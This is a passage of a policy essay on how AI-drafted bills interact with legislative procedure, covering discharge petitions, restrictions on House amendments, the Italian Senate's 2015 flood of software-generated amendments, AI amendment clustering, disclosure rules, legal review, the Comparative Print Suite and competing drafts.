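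A committee that expected this would release the bills for the programmes at 75 and 85 without waiting for a petition. The procedure could then change the law without anyone using it, which is another reason not to read much into the 4 percent success rate. But if committees anticipate petitions, the record number of successes since 2025 is harder to explain. Perhaps the leaders misjudged their members, or perhaps they would rather lose openly than schedule a bill that most of their party opposes, since a Speaker whom the House has overruled can at least tell his party that he resisted.

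Some members also lose more than others by signing. Suppose a law is at 60, so that a majority-party member who wants 50 would gain 10 from a vote. A retiring member might lose 5 by signing, while a member who hopes to chair a committee might lose 40. If the petition needs only five signatures from the majority party, five retiring members can supply them. If it needs 34, it must also attract members with careers to protect, and the law probably stays at 60. The petition's success therefore depends on how much the last signer it needs would lose, and a narrow majority reduces that loss because fewer majority-party members have to sign.

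### Refused drafts and missing ideas

A discharge petition in the House starts with a specific bill. The bill has a number, a text and a date on which it went to committee, and some members already want it to pass. If an AI system refuses to draft something, there may be much less for a petition to refer to.

Suppose a state legislature required its members to send every proposal through one AI system, which checked it against the state's constitution and budget limits before drafting a bill. No legislature is known to do this. The Byrd Bot, which checks Republican budget proposals against a Senate rule, only gives advice. But if the mandatory system wrongly rejected a $17 minimum wage as too expensive, the effect would be much like a committee chair refusing to schedule a bill. The sponsor would know what the system had rejected, and she could look for colleagues who supported the proposal.

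She would still have only a description of what she wanted and no text. She could perhaps do what Massie did in his petitions and put the wording in the special rule herself, but a part-time legislator with no staff may not be able to. Unless she also had a right to a draft, being able to force a vote would be of little use to her.

A petition would not work for an option that the system leaves out. If an aide asks for ways to raise low incomes and the list omits the minimum wage, nobody has rejected a proposal, so members who would have supported an increase have no reason to look for one another. In the House, by contrast, more than 200 Democrats often want a blocked bill before anyone files a petition for it.

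A weak draft falls between a refusal and an omission. The sponsor might ask for $17 next year and receive a bill that reaches $17 after eight years. House committees can do something similar when they send a bill to the floor to cancel a petition. If members could challenge only outright refusals, a supplier could avoid every challenge by having its system always produce some draft.

### A proposal for a right to another draft

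No legislature seems to have a discharge procedure for drafts. What follows is a proposal for one, using the House's numbers.

The right would apply only where a chamber requires members to use a particular AI system. A sponsor could invoke it if the system rejected her request, did not answer within five legislative days or returned a draft she considered unfaithful. She would then circulate the request among her colleagues, and if 44 members signed it, about a tenth of the House, legislative counsel would have to write a bill from it within 15 legislative days. If the signers wanted a faster draft, they could choose an AI system from a different company, but a lawyer would still have to check the draft.

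The sponsor could then introduce the bill and, with 218 signatures, force a vote on it. The usual 30-day wait would start on the day she invoked the right instead of the day the bill reached committee. If she found the first 44 signers within 15 days, the dispute over the draft would not delay her petition.

Floor time is scarce, so it makes sense to require a majority before a bill can take any of it against the leaders' wishes. A draft takes only some of the lawyers' time, so the threshold for requesting one can be lower. If each member could sign two requests a year, the House's 870 signatures would be enough for 19 drafts, a small number compared with the more than 30,000 bills its lawyers prepared in the last full Congress.

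Where a legislature can afford enough lawyers, it would be simpler and better to drop the first threshold and let any member ask for a human draft, as members of the US House can now. Colorado's GAVEL amendment took a similar approach to committees by guaranteeing every bill a vote without a petition. The 44 signatures are for chambers that have replaced most of their drafters with software, although even these would have to keep some lawyers who could write a bill without the software.

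In the earlier drafting example, a member who wanted 50 might accept an AI draft as high as 70 if she had no practical alternative. If she considered using the petition as bad as a law 12 points from her ideal, she would use it to replace any draft above 62. The right to petition would limit how far a compulsory drafting system could move the law, provided she noticed the number in the draft.

### What the right would cost

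Delay would be the most obvious drawback. Even without setbacks, a rejected proposal would take up to 39 legislative days to reach a vote, so the right would be nearly useless late in a session.

Some members would misuse the right. A sponsor could word a request so that the system was bound to reject it, then campaign against the "censorship" of her idea. The limit of two signatures a year would discourage this but not stop it. Leaders could also answer a petition with a rival bill, as Republicans did with the Star Act, or repeal the right when the chamber next adopted its rules.

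Publishing the names would involve the same trade-off as in the House. The first 44 members would only be asking to read a bill, so their names could stay confidential, as requests to the House's lawyers already do. The 218 who demanded a vote should sign publicly, because voters have a stronger claim to know who is trying to change the law.

The chamber would also need a record of rejected requests. A bill that a committee ignores remains on a public list, but the only trace of a chatbot's refusal may be on an aide's screen or in the supplier's files. The chamber would have to store each request and response with the date and the version of the system. It should keep this record itself, since the supplier would have an interest in the outcome of any dispute.

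A record of members' requests to the drafting system would be sensitive because it would show what they had considered and dropped. Each member could control the release of her own entries, and an officer of the chamber could publish totals by subject. If the system had rejected 40 of 50 requests about data privacy and 2 of 50 about roads, members would have good reason to find out why.

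## Can the right to offer amendments correct a bill written by AI?

The right to offer amendments can correct a bill written by AI if someone spots the problem before the vote, writes a replacement and gets the chamber to vote on it. Getting that vote has become very hard in the US House, because the majority party's leaders bar amendments to most of the bills that come up under special rules. AI makes the replacement easier to write, but if it becomes too easy, members could offer so many amendments that leaders would have a good reason to restrict the right further.

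Where members have the right to offer amendments, a majority can correct a bill whether a committee chair, a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote it. Under an open rule, for example, a majority that wants to spend 50 million dollars can replace a draft's 60 million.

### How the House narrowed the right

In 1977 and 1978, about 85 percent of the House's special rules were open. Roll Call's *Time to Strike a Fair Balance on Floor Amendments* (2014) describes a decline in every Congress since the early 1990s, whichever party was in charge. Leaders increasingly used closed rules for the bills they cared about most and structured rules for less important ones. In 2017 and 2018, the House adopted no open rules. In 2025, there were 95 closed rules, and members could offer amendments to only about 18 of the measures the Rules Committee sent to the floor.

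House leaders usually defend limits on amendments by pointing to the size of the chamber. If every member offered one amendment to a bill, with ten minutes of debate on each, the debate alone would last more than 72 hours. As a compromise, a structured rule allows only the amendments chosen by the Rules Committee, which asks members to submit them in advance through its website. This saves time, but it also means that the party that wrote the bill decides which changes the House will consider.

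Until 2021, the minority party could usually propose a change to a bill even under a closed rule. Just before the final vote, one of its members could offer a motion to recommit with instructions. If the House agreed, the bill formally went back to committee with orders to return it immediately with a particular change, but in practice the House made the change on the spot and went on to the final vote.

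The motion rarely succeeded, but it was a real opportunity to change a bill. In February 2019 Republicans used it to amend a bill requiring background checks for more gun sales. Their amendment required a report to the immigration authorities when an unauthorised immigrant tried to buy a gun, and it passed by 220 to 209 with the support of 26 Democrats. That July they came within a few votes of exempting small businesses from the minimum wage bill.

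Democratic leaders saw many of these motions as traps for members from competitive districts, who had to break with their party or vote against something that sounded popular. In January 2021 the Democratic majority removed the instructions. The motion now only sends the bill back to committee, and members cannot debate it. Republicans kept the change after they won the House in 2022. Minority members now describe the amendment they would have offered if the rules allowed it, then move to recommit the bill without it.

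A minority that dislikes one clause therefore has no guaranteed way to propose a replacement. Under a closed rule, members can only accept or reject the whole bill, including any clause that a drafting tool supplied and nobody discussed.

### Amendments that the majority party opposed

Leaders have reason to worry about amendments. In *Amendment Politics and Agenda Setting* (2018), Daniel Magleby, Nathan Monroe and Gregory Robinson found that the House majority party gets rolled (most of its members vote no, but the measure passes anyway) more often on amendments than on final passage. Studies that look only at final passage can therefore overstate the majority's control.

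A well-known example is the Stupak amendment of November 2009. Democratic leaders were short of votes for their health insurance bill. Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat who opposed abortion, and several allies refused to support it without stricter limits on federal money for insurance plans that covered abortion. The leaders let him offer an amendment with those limits. It passed by 240 to 194, although Democrats voted 194 to 64 against it. The House then passed the bill by 220 to 215, so it would have failed if three supporters had switched sides.

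The Democratic leaders controlled the agenda but allowed a vote that rolled their party, because passing the bill mattered more to them than avoiding the roll. But the law that Congress enacted in March 2010 used the Senate's text on abortion instead of Stupak's, and he settled for an executive order from President Obama.

*The Cost of Majority‐Party Bias* examines whether such bargains are common, using every amendment that the Rules Committee considered when it wrote structured rules from 2005 to 2010. The results are mixed, but moderate members of the majority party often got amendments in return for supporting their leaders' control of the floor. This may partly explain why the member who wants to spend 52 million dollars accepts leaders who keep existing spending at 60 million, since she gives up a vote on that programme but gets an amendment to some other bill.

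Amendments can also move a bill further from what the minority wants. Burke told Congress that the Armed Services Committee approved the annual defence bill for 2025 by 57 votes to 1. The House then agreed to 338 of the more than 1,387 amendments filed, including Republican ones on abortion travel, transgender medical care and diversity programmes. It passed the amended bill by only 217 to 199, with nearly all Democrats opposed. Many of the 338 amendments were minor, but a few were enough to turn a bipartisan bill into a partisan one. A large number of amendments therefore does not prove that the minority had much influence.

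### What one guaranteed amendment is worth

Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015), in *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking*, worked out how much a minority could gain from small rights and resources when the majority has more of both. Applied to the spending line, their main example has members' preferences spread evenly from 0 to $100 million, so the median member wants $50 million. The majority leader wants $75 million, the minority leader wants $25 million, and existing law sets spending at $40 million.

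With a final offer, the majority leader can get spending of 60, as the committee did in the earlier example. She can raise it further by trading favours for votes, such as help with a member's other bills or support from friendly interest groups. She gives something up with each favour, so she stops when another small increase in spending is no longer worth the favours it requires, which in the example happens at about 74.

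Now suppose the minority leader can offer one amendment and nobody trades favours. If the majority leader proposes 60, the minority leader offers 41, which is slightly closer to 50 and wins. If the majority leader proposes 55, an amendment to 46 beats it. The majority leader can foresee this, so she proposes 50.

| What the party leaders can do | Spending after the vote |
|---|---|
| The majority makes a final offer | 60 |
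| The majority makes a final offer and trades favours | About 74 |
| The minority has one amendment, and nobody trades favours | 50 |
| The minority has one amendment, and only the majority trades favours | About 72 |
| Both trade favours, but the minority has no amendment | Below 50 |

The amendment helps the minority much less if the majority leader can trade favours, since it lowers spending only from about 74 to 72. But she then has to give about 2.4 times as much compensation in total. Without the amendment, she has to compensate only members who want spending between 50 and about 57. With it, she has to compensate everyone up to 72, because the minority leader could otherwise win some of them over with an amendment closer to what they want.

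Giving the minority leader favours to trade makes a bigger difference. The majority leader then has to win votes so securely that her opponent would not find it worthwhile to win them back. This takes so many favours that she would leave any existing law between about 44 and 75 unchanged. Krehbiel and colleagues cautiously suggest that a small stock of favours may help a minority more than a formal right to propose amendments. They did not work out what happens when the minority has both.

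The minority's amendment never passes in this model, even when it moves the law by 10 million dollars, because it works by changing the bill that the majority proposes. So the motion to recommit could have mattered before the House changed it in 2021, even though it usually failed, and counting successful motions would understate the loss. The effect may still have been small, because the House majority has plenty of favours to offer. Nobody has tested the model's predictions against the 2021 change.

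For AI-drafted bills, the model's most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows exactly what the bill does. The minority leader can counter a proposal of 60 with an amendment of 41 only because she knows the bill proposes 60. If the draft raises spending through a definition she has not noticed, she has no reason to offer an amendment, so the majority leader has no reason to fear one.

### Repairing an AI draft

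Amendments work best for changing a choice that is visible and self-contained, such as a number or a date. If a chatbot's draft phases in a minimum wage increase over eight years and a majority wants six, almost any aide could write the amendment.

Definitions are harder to correct. Suppose an AI-drafted child care bill counts a grandparent who lives with the family as part of the household. The income limit is $48,000 for a household of three and $56,000 for a household of four. A family of three earns $47,000 and lives with a grandmother who has a $12,000 pension. Counting her makes it a household of four with an income of $59,000, so the family gets nothing. An aide notices this and writes an amendment that leaves grandparents out of the definition, which makes the family eligible.

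A second family of three earns $50,000 and lives with a grandfather who has no income. Under the original draft they qualify as a household of four. The amendment makes them a household of three, and they lose their child care money. The aide could have fixed the problem by excluding grandparents' pensions from income while still counting the grandparents as household members, but only if she understood that the definition affected both the income and the limit. A drafting lawyer would probably have asked about this, but the backlog in the House's drafting office makes such help harder to get in the last days before a vote.

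Legislators and their staff may not have time to find all of these problems. Suppose a long bill contains 200 choices that its sponsor never discussed, and an aide needs 15 minutes to check each one against existing law. Checking them all would take 50 hours. The House normally requires a bill's text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, though a special rule can waive this. An aide who worked ten hours a day for those three days would check only 120 choices. Under a structured rule, the deadline for amendments often comes even earlier. Software could speed up the checking, if members of both parties can use it.

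Amendments can do little to restore an option that a drafting tool has left out altogether, because the House requires amendments to be relevant to the bill and applies this rule strictly. For example, a member could not add a higher minimum wage to a bill on child care tax credits. Supporters would need a separate bill, which would have to go through its own committee and wait its turn for floor time.

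### Millions of amendments in the Italian Senate

Even before language models could write laws, software could produce amendments with almost no effort. In 2015 the Italian Senate debated a constitutional reform that would have replaced it with a much weaker chamber. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League, filed 82,730,460 amendments, according to Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill* (2015).

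Calderoli used three algorithms to produce variants of an amendment by moving commas and replacing words with related ones. Blitz Quotidiano's *Calderoli Palazzo Madama cyberguerra all'ultimo* quotes his explanation, in which "pear" became "fruit" and then "vegetable". Luigi Zanda, who led the governing Democratic Party's senators, said Calderoli had openly admitted that he aimed to use the mass of amendments as leverage to get some of his own proposals into the reform.

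Calderoli withdrew around 10 million of them, The Local reported. The Senate's staff then numbered and sorted the remaining 72 million. On 29 September the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, refused to accept them. According to the official record, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), he reasoned that he had to judge whether each amendment was admissible and could not do so within the timetable the Senate had adopted. He put the original total at 85 million and estimated that assessing them would take 17 years, which works out at one every six seconds, day and night.

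Grasso deliberately called the amendments "irricevibili", meaning that the Senate could not receive them, rather than "inammissibili", which would have been a judgement on their content. Opposition senators thought it dangerous to reject amendments without judging their content. Raffaele Volpi, also of the Northern League, objected that Grasso was excluding amendments because he had no time to read them. Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement asked who would set the limit next time. A later president could reject 1,000 amendments on the same ground if the Senate had only a day, or 100 if it had a few hours.

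Grasso replied that the case was exceptional and that nobody could confuse the Five Star Movement's 117 amendments with 85 million. He was surely right about this case, since no legislature can let one member stop it for 17 years. But Crimi had found a weakness in the reasoning, because the number of amendments a chamber can assess depends on how much time it allows, and the majority can vote for a shorter timetable.

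Zanda supported the ruling but also wanted to require a handwritten signature on every amendment. Grasso had chosen not to base the ruling on the missing signatures, because a Senate committee had already accepted unsigned electronic amendments to the same bill. A signature rule would have stopped Calderoli, because signing 72 million amendments at five seconds each would take more than eleven years without a break. But it would not stop a senator from submitting 1,000 amendments, which would take less than an hour and a half to sign. Debating each of them for ten minutes would take a chamber about 167 hours.

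The ruling left about 380,000 amendments that the League had first filed in committee and about 3,500 that senators had submitted in writing, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega*. Grasso cut more the next day. The government still faced 19 secret votes on the first article, and it might lose any of them because party leaders could not see which of their senators rebelled.

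Roberto Cociancich, a Democratic senator, proposed an amendment to rewrite the whole article. If it passed, every other amendment to the article would lapse. Italians call this a "canguro", or kangaroo, because the chamber jumps over the remaining votes. Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato scontro sul canguro che cancella 19 voti segreti* reported that Calderoli called it an attack on democracy. The Senate adopted Cociancich's amendment on 1 October and the bill on 13 October. By 24 November the lower house was debating the Senate's new version, according to the record of the Camera dei Deputati (2015). Parliament gave final approval in April 2016, but voters rejected the reform in a referendum that December.

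Calderoli's amendments therefore failed to stop the bill in Parliament, and they gave the Senate's president a new ground for rejecting amendments. The kangaroo amendment also removed proposals that his software had not generated. The minority as a whole may have had less chance to change the bill than if he had filed a few hundred serious amendments.

Amendments written by a language model would be harder to deal with than those generated by Calderoli's algorithms. An amendment that only moves a comma is an obvious duplicate, but a model could write 1,000 amendments that differ in wording and slightly in substance. Stokel-Walker warns that template amendments could overwhelm a legislature this way even though each one looks plausible.

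### Who decides which amendments are alike?

The Italian Senate now uses AI to group amendments with similar wording, which helps staff analyse them and arrange the votes. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) presents the system. *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments*, published by the IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, describes it as an experiment for handling surges in amendments, such as those caused by filibusters. Carlo Marchetti, who heads the office that develops the Senate's information systems, says the sorting is almost instant. Staff then review the groups and can change them, and the system makes no decisions without supervision.

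Similar wording is a poor guide to similar effect. Suppose a bill contains the sentence "The minister may pay each parent 500 euros." One senator proposes changing "may" to "shall", another proposes changing 500 to 5,000, and a third proposes adding a comma. All three amendments leave the sentence almost identical, but the first turns a choice into a duty, the second multiplies the payment by ten, and the third has no effect. A fourth senator proposes replacing the sentence with "Every parent is entitled to 500 euros from the ministry." This has almost the same effect as the first senator's version but shares few words with it.

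The Senate is looking into software that compares meaning as well as wording. Such software might group the first and fourth amendments together, but someone would still have to decide how similar two proposals must be to count as the same. Suppose a strict setting divides 1,000 amendments into 200 groups and a loose one into 20. If the chamber votes once on each group, whoever chooses the setting decides whether members get 200 votes or 20. Denying a distinct proposal its own vote is negative agenda power, even if the person doing it sees it as a technical task.

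There is no sign that the Italian Senate has used its system to deny anyone a vote, and review by human staff is a sensible precaution. But that review could weaken under pressure. Staff need the system most when they face tens of thousands of amendments the night before a debate, and that is also when they will not read every group closely.

IPU's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* lists some useful tests for software that groups similar amendments. The number and size of the groups should stay stable when staff run it again, and users should be able to understand how it measures similarity. Neither test would catch a system that consistently groups amendments using "may" with those using "shall". A better protection would be to let the senator who filed an amendment remove it from its group for a separate vote. To prevent abuse, the chamber could limit how often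 each senator does this.

### A fixed number, chosen by the minority

A chamber that limits separate votes might as well limit amendments directly and let the minority choose which ones to offer. The US House's motion to recommit worked this way, with a limit of one amendment. Krehbiel and colleagues' model suggests that even one can matter. A limit also makes flooding pointless, because a party that used software to generate 72 million amendments could still offer only a few, and no official would need to sort the rest.

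One amendment is too few for a long bill with many unexamined choices. The number could rise with the bill's length, for example one for every 50 pages, with a minimum of two. The 1,008-page defence bill would have given the minority 20 amendments. At ten minutes each, debate would take three hours and twenty minutes, plus voting time. The Rules Committee could still reject an amendment for breaking a standing rule, such as the one on relevance, but not because the majority disliked it or might lose the vote. In a chamber with several opposition parties, they could divide the amendments in proportion to their seats.

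The minority would probably use many of its amendments to embarrass the majority, which Democrats complained Republicans were doing before 2021. A party leader with 20 amendments would rather force a vote on immigration than fix the definition of a household. Corrections should therefore have a separate route, so that they do not compete with political amendments. The House could guarantee a vote on any amendment with, say, ten sponsors from each party, and vote on the uncontroversial ones together, as it already does with many amendments to the defence bill. This would also help moderate members of the majority, who get nothing from a quota controlled by the minority's leaders.

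A majority could repeal all this, as the House did with the instructions in 2021. It could also evade the quota by changing the bill after the minority has chosen its amendments. The special rule for the 2019 minimum wage bill both changed the bill's text and set the terms of debate. The period for choosing amendments should therefore begin only when the text is final, and restart if the leaders change it.

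## Which checks can act on a draft before lawmakers vote?

Before lawmakers vote on a draft, they can ask its sponsor how AI helped write it, have a lawyer review it, use software to see how it would change existing law, or compare it with a draft from another source. Legal review and the software are best at catching legal errors. A competing draft is most likely to reveal an option that an AI system left out, but it fails when both drafters leave out the same thing. These checks have to happen early, because the right to offer amendments is of little use until someone has found a problem.

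### What a sponsor could disclose

A disclosure rule would require each sponsor to attach a statement to her bill. At a minimum, the statement would name the AI system she used. A fuller one would also include the instructions she gave it and the options she rejected.

Suppose a member types a 30-word request for a tax credit to help working parents pay for child care, and a chatbot produces a ten-page bill. Her colleagues would learn much more about the bill from her instructions than from the name of the chatbot. If the bill gives nothing to parents who owe no income tax, and she never mentioned them, that choice probably came from the chatbot, and a colleague could ask her whether she agrees with it.

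A list of rejected options would also make it easier for other people to notice options that never came up, which the sponsor can't disclose herself. If the chatbot had suggested a credit, a deduction and a subsidy for employers, a colleague might notice that the list has no grants.

No legislature seems to require any of this. McQue quotes Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer and consultant, who says the public has no real ability to question how and why lawmakers used these tools.

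Legislators have been more willing to propose disclosure rules for lawyers. In 2026 California's legislature sent the governor a bill that would make lawyers disclose when they use generative AI to produce court documents, according to California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026). A New York bill would also require a sworn statement that a person had checked the AI's work, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* A 2024 proposal in the Washington State Legislature would make anyone who files a court document name the specific AI tool they used and explain how they used it.

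Such rules suit courts better than legislatures. A judge can punish a lawyer for a false statement, and the other side's lawyers have good reason to check every citation. A legislature could refuse to accept a bill without a statement, but it could rarely prove that a statement was false, because AI drafting seldom leaves a trace in the text.

A disclosure rule would probably get honest statements from offices that already check AI text carefully, but miss many of those that don't. One congressional aide told Politico that using AI still feels taboo and that people who use it tend not to talk about it, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026). Bar-Siman-Tov's *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of "shadow AI", tools that legislators and staff use without approval and without telling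 anyone.

Even honest disclosure may change votes for bad reasons, or not at all. Rosário thought that revealing ChatGPT's role would have kept his water meter ordinance from a vote. If members reject sound bills because a chatbot wrote them, sponsors will learn to hide the chatbot's role. Members will also stop reading the label if nearly every bill carries it. In the autocomplete experiments described earlier, telling people about the tool's bias did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

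A more specific statement might avoid some of these problems. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) recommend fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance. They follow their own advice, disclosing that a model helped them gather and combine sources, wrote the first draft of their summary table and helped with the final editing. A sponsor could similarly state that a chatbot corrected the grammar in section 2 of her bill but wrote the definitions in section 3, so that a busy reader would know to check section 3 first.

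A member's instructions to the AI are harder to publish because they can show what she considered and gave up. If she had to publish them, she might switch to a private account. She could instead give them in confidence to the lawyer who reviews her bill, and the lawyer could compare what she asked for with the draft she got.

### Review by a lawyer

In South Dakota, legal staff at the Legislative Research Council must review every bill before it gets onto the session's list, according to *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement* (Hult, 2026). The council's head, John McCullough, doubts that any AI tool can reliably find conflicts between a bill and existing law. He once asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative issue, and its answer cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he pointed this out, the chatbot attributed the law to North Dakota,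 which has no such law either.

A lawyer who looks up every citation will catch that kind of error. South Dakota lawmakers told Hult they were largely confident that the council's review and the legislature's several votes would remove mistakes. They may be right, but nobody seems to have counted how many errors the review catches or misses.

Legal review also has a narrow purpose. A lawyer can warn a sponsor that her bill conflicts with the tax code, but a neutral one will not normally tell her that a grant would be better policy than a credit. The lawyer may never learn that she didn't consider a grant.

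The US House does not require a legal review, and a client who chooses the "formatting only" track does not get one. With a label on each bill, other members could at least see which kind of help it had received. But the law makes members' dealings with the office confidential, so the House would need the sponsor's consent or a change in the law to add the label. Some readers might also take "reviewed" to mean that a lawyer approved of the policy.

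Compulsory review would delay bills if fixing an AI draft took longer than writing one from scratch. Suppose a state's drafting lawyers have a total of 400 hours a week and receive 50 requests, each of which takes eight hours to draft from scratch, so they can just keep up. If half the requests instead arrive as AI drafts that take ten hours each to fix, the lawyers need 450 hours a week and fall 50 hours behind. After 20 weeks they are 1,000 hours behind, and a new request waits two and a half weeks before anyone looks at it.

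Members can skip a long queue for review where review is optional, as in the US House. If review is compulsory, a bill still in the queue when the session ends can die. A legislature that required review to protect itself from a chatbot's wording would then have given its own lawyers negative agenda power, the power to keep bills from reaching a vote, even if they never delayed one on purpose.

It is unclear whether AI has lengthened the queue in the US House by increasing the number of requests. The 72 percent rise reported earlier covered only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Over the first 13 months, The Next Web reports, the office received 23,239 requests, up 5.7 percent from 21,979 in the same period of the previous Congress. Requests after the first 60 days were therefore about 6 percent lower than in the previous Congress. If AI strained the office during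 those months, it was probably because individual drafts took longer to fix. The figures end in early 2026, so they provide little evidence of what has happened since.

A deadline would limit the lawyers' power to delay. For example, if they had not finished within 15 working days, the sponsor could introduce her bill with a notice that no lawyer had reviewed it. The lawyers could also save time by setting the AI draft aside and working from the sponsor's instructions. An adviser to the House office told Politico that fixing a chatbot's bill takes longer than writing a new one. If so, the sponsor's original 30-word request may be more useful to the lawyers than the ten-page AI draft.

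### The Comparative Print Suite

Many bills are hard to understand without the laws they would change. Representative Tom Graves of Georgia gave the example of a bill containing the line "strike this" (Roll Call, 2019). That line could remove 100 pages of existing law, and a member reading the bill would not know what was on those pages.

Since 1929, House committees have had to publish a comparison showing how each bill they send to the floor would affect existing law. For a large bill, experts used to spend weeks applying thousands of changes to hundreds of statutes by hand. In October 2022 the House gave its staff the Comparative Print Suite, software that does much of this work automatically.

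In *Executing United States Bills into Law*, Mador-Haim and Hershowitz (2023) describe a system they helped build. It searches a bill for phrases such as "is amended", which usually introduce a change to existing law. It then translates each change into a formal computer language, finds the affected provision in a database of laws, makes the change and displays the result.

For example, a bill might remove the word "or" from the end of a subparagraph. The software finds the subparagraph, checks that it ends with "or" and shows the text without it. If a bill removes "President" from a section that uses the word three times, the software gives a warning or an error unless the bill includes the phrase "each place it appears".

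The Office of the Clerk's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* lists the Suite as AI, but unlike a chatbot, it applies changes that are already in the bill and does not compose new text. Its builders studied 284,094 amending phrases in bills from 2005 to 2018 and wrote a grammar to cover them. Ari Hershowitz, one of the builders, told Politico that the Suite has no hallucinations. He has an interest in the product, but its design supports his claim.

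The error messages are useful for AI-written bills. In the earlier example, a bill strikes "$500" from section 12(b) of an act when the figure is in section 12(c). The Suite would fail to find "$500" in section 12(b) and return an error. The drafter could then correct the citation before the bill went any further.

But suppose section 12(b) also contains "$500" as the fine for a late application. The Suite would double the fine and leave the payment unchanged, without returning an error. It would display the change accurately, but someone who knew what the sponsor wanted would still have to notice that the wrong amount had changed.

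In a test on bills from 2021 and 2022, the system completed 69 percent of 194,151 changes to existing law. It could not interpret the wording of 5.5 percent. For about 12 percent it could not find the law, mostly because the database was incomplete. For another 11 percent the law did not contain the expected text, because of a problem with the data or a mistake in the bill. Mador-Haim and Hershowitz do not explain the remaining 2 percent or so, and they do not report how many of the completed changes were correct.

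So many errors came from gaps in the software or its data that staff could learn to ignore them all, including those that reveal a real mistake. The test also came before chatbots were common in congressional offices. The builders based their grammar on bills that had advanced beyond introduction, because their drafting is more standardised. An AI draft with unusual phrasing might produce more errors, though these would at least warn the drafter that something was odd.

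All House staff can use the Suite to compare two versions of a bill, but only those who have taken an online course can use it to see how a bill would change existing law. The Office of the Clerk (2026) reported in July that more than 400 House staff had this advanced access, which is about one per member, or fewer if some of them work for committees. Everyone in the House's drafting office also has it, and more than 70 Senate aides were using it in a pilot.

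A House rule goes further. Before considering a bill that would change a statute, the House must publish a searchable comparison with current law "to the greatest extent practicable", according to Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*. The rule also requires a comparison when the text coming to the floor differs from the version the committee reported. Slides from the Clerk's office, published by the Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2018), give the example of a new version from the Rules Committee. This second comparison could expose a late change like the one to the 2019 minimum wage bill.

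The House can waive its own rules, however, and the public still cannot use the Suite. The American Governance Institute, an advocacy group, asked Congress in *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills* to have the Clerk study how to open the software or its results to everyone. Public access would let journalists and outside experts look for mistakes that 400 busy aides had missed.

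The Suite's biggest limitation is that it shows changes in text but not their effects on people. It could mark a new definition of "household" but would not show which families lose their child care money. A bill that creates a new programme may change no existing text, so the Suite would have nothing to mark. The Suite also cannot show an option that is missing from the bill.

A language model could explain a bill's effects in plain English, but its explanation would need checking too. According to an unofficial hearing summary from Govly (2026), the Congressional Research Service found that AI-written bill summaries met its accuracy standard only about 3 percent of the time. The standard may be so strict that a summary could fail over a small error. Even so, it makes sense to keep a tool that displays the actual changes separate from one that describes them.

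### A second draft from someone else

A sponsor can give the same request to another AI system or a human drafter and compare the results. The differences matter more than which draft is better, because they show her the choices her request left open. For example, one child care bill might give the credit to parents who owe no tax while the other does not, or one might start in January and the other in July.

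Two AI systems trained on similar text may miss the same option. Fourie and colleagues point out that what is absent from a model's training data will be largely absent from its output. The Swedish study described earlier found similar patterns of support for policies in texts from four of the six models it tested.

Suppose an AI system leaves out an option the sponsor would have wanted in 30 percent of cases. If a second system has the same omission rate and its omissions are independent of the first's, both will leave the option out in 9 percent of cases. But if the second system misses 80 percent of the options the first one misses, both will leave the option out in 24 percent of cases, so the second draft barely reduces the risk. A human drafter who misses half of what the first system misses would reduce it to 15 percent.

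These numbers are invented, and no legislature seems to have tested how often a second draft reveals a missing option. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, asked for $650,000 for a related trial. Eight congressional offices and agencies would each compare at least two AI products. The trial is meant to help them catch up with new technology through hands-on testing, and comparing products would keep them from committing too early to one supplier. The House drafting office would get $50,000, and its lawyers could also use the trial to see whether the products leave out the same options.

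Existing laws are another source of alternatives. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota senator and lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She told Hult that AI summaries showed her where to look, and her research helped a colleague write amendments to his bill. A survey of other states can reveal options that a chatbot would have left out of its draft. A chatbot used for the survey may miss a state's law or cite one that doesn't exist, but a legislator can look up the laws it cites.

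The Office of the Clerk reports that the Library of Congress is also testing a program that finds bills with similar text. The program could help a sponsor find an earlier version of her idea. It seems less likely to find a different approach to the same problem, since a bill for a grant programme and a bill for a tax credit may share few words.

Members of the other party often have the best reason to look for omissions in a draft. A sponsor who likes her draft has little reason to spend an afternoon on another one, while an opponent would be glad to find that hers leaves out the District of Columbia. The minority therefore needs access to the same tools as the majority, on the same terms and at the same time. Its requests also need to be kept private, or the majority could learn about its amendments in advance.

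The Comparative Print Suite is a reasonable model, since access to its advanced features depends on training, not party. Other tools are less evenly available. The Byrd Bot belongs to a group of House Republicans, so Democrats would have to build their own. Wilson reports that congressional aides are often unsure which AI tools they may use, and that getting a new one approved can take more than a year. Nonpartisan staff can also be at a disadvantage. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write bills with commercial AI, but the House's drafting lawyers cannot use it to review them. However, Burke testified that a group of staff in the lawyers' office are evaluating Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

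Equal access will not help if both parties use the same system and it omits the same option for both. Competing drafts also take time to read, and one written by a person adds to the drafting lawyers' queue. It would be sensible to save competing drafts for bills with a real chance of passing, and to let the committee's senior minority member ask for one. A lawyer could write it from the sponsor's original instructions without first reading the AI's version, which might steer the lawyer towards the same choices.

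### What the guidelines cover

Few parliaments have rules on using AI. Bar-Siman-Tov cites a survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union in which 29 percent of parliaments used AI in 2024, up from 10 percent in 2020. Only 7 percent had comprehensive laws and internal regulations on its use, and 14 percent had internal procedures.

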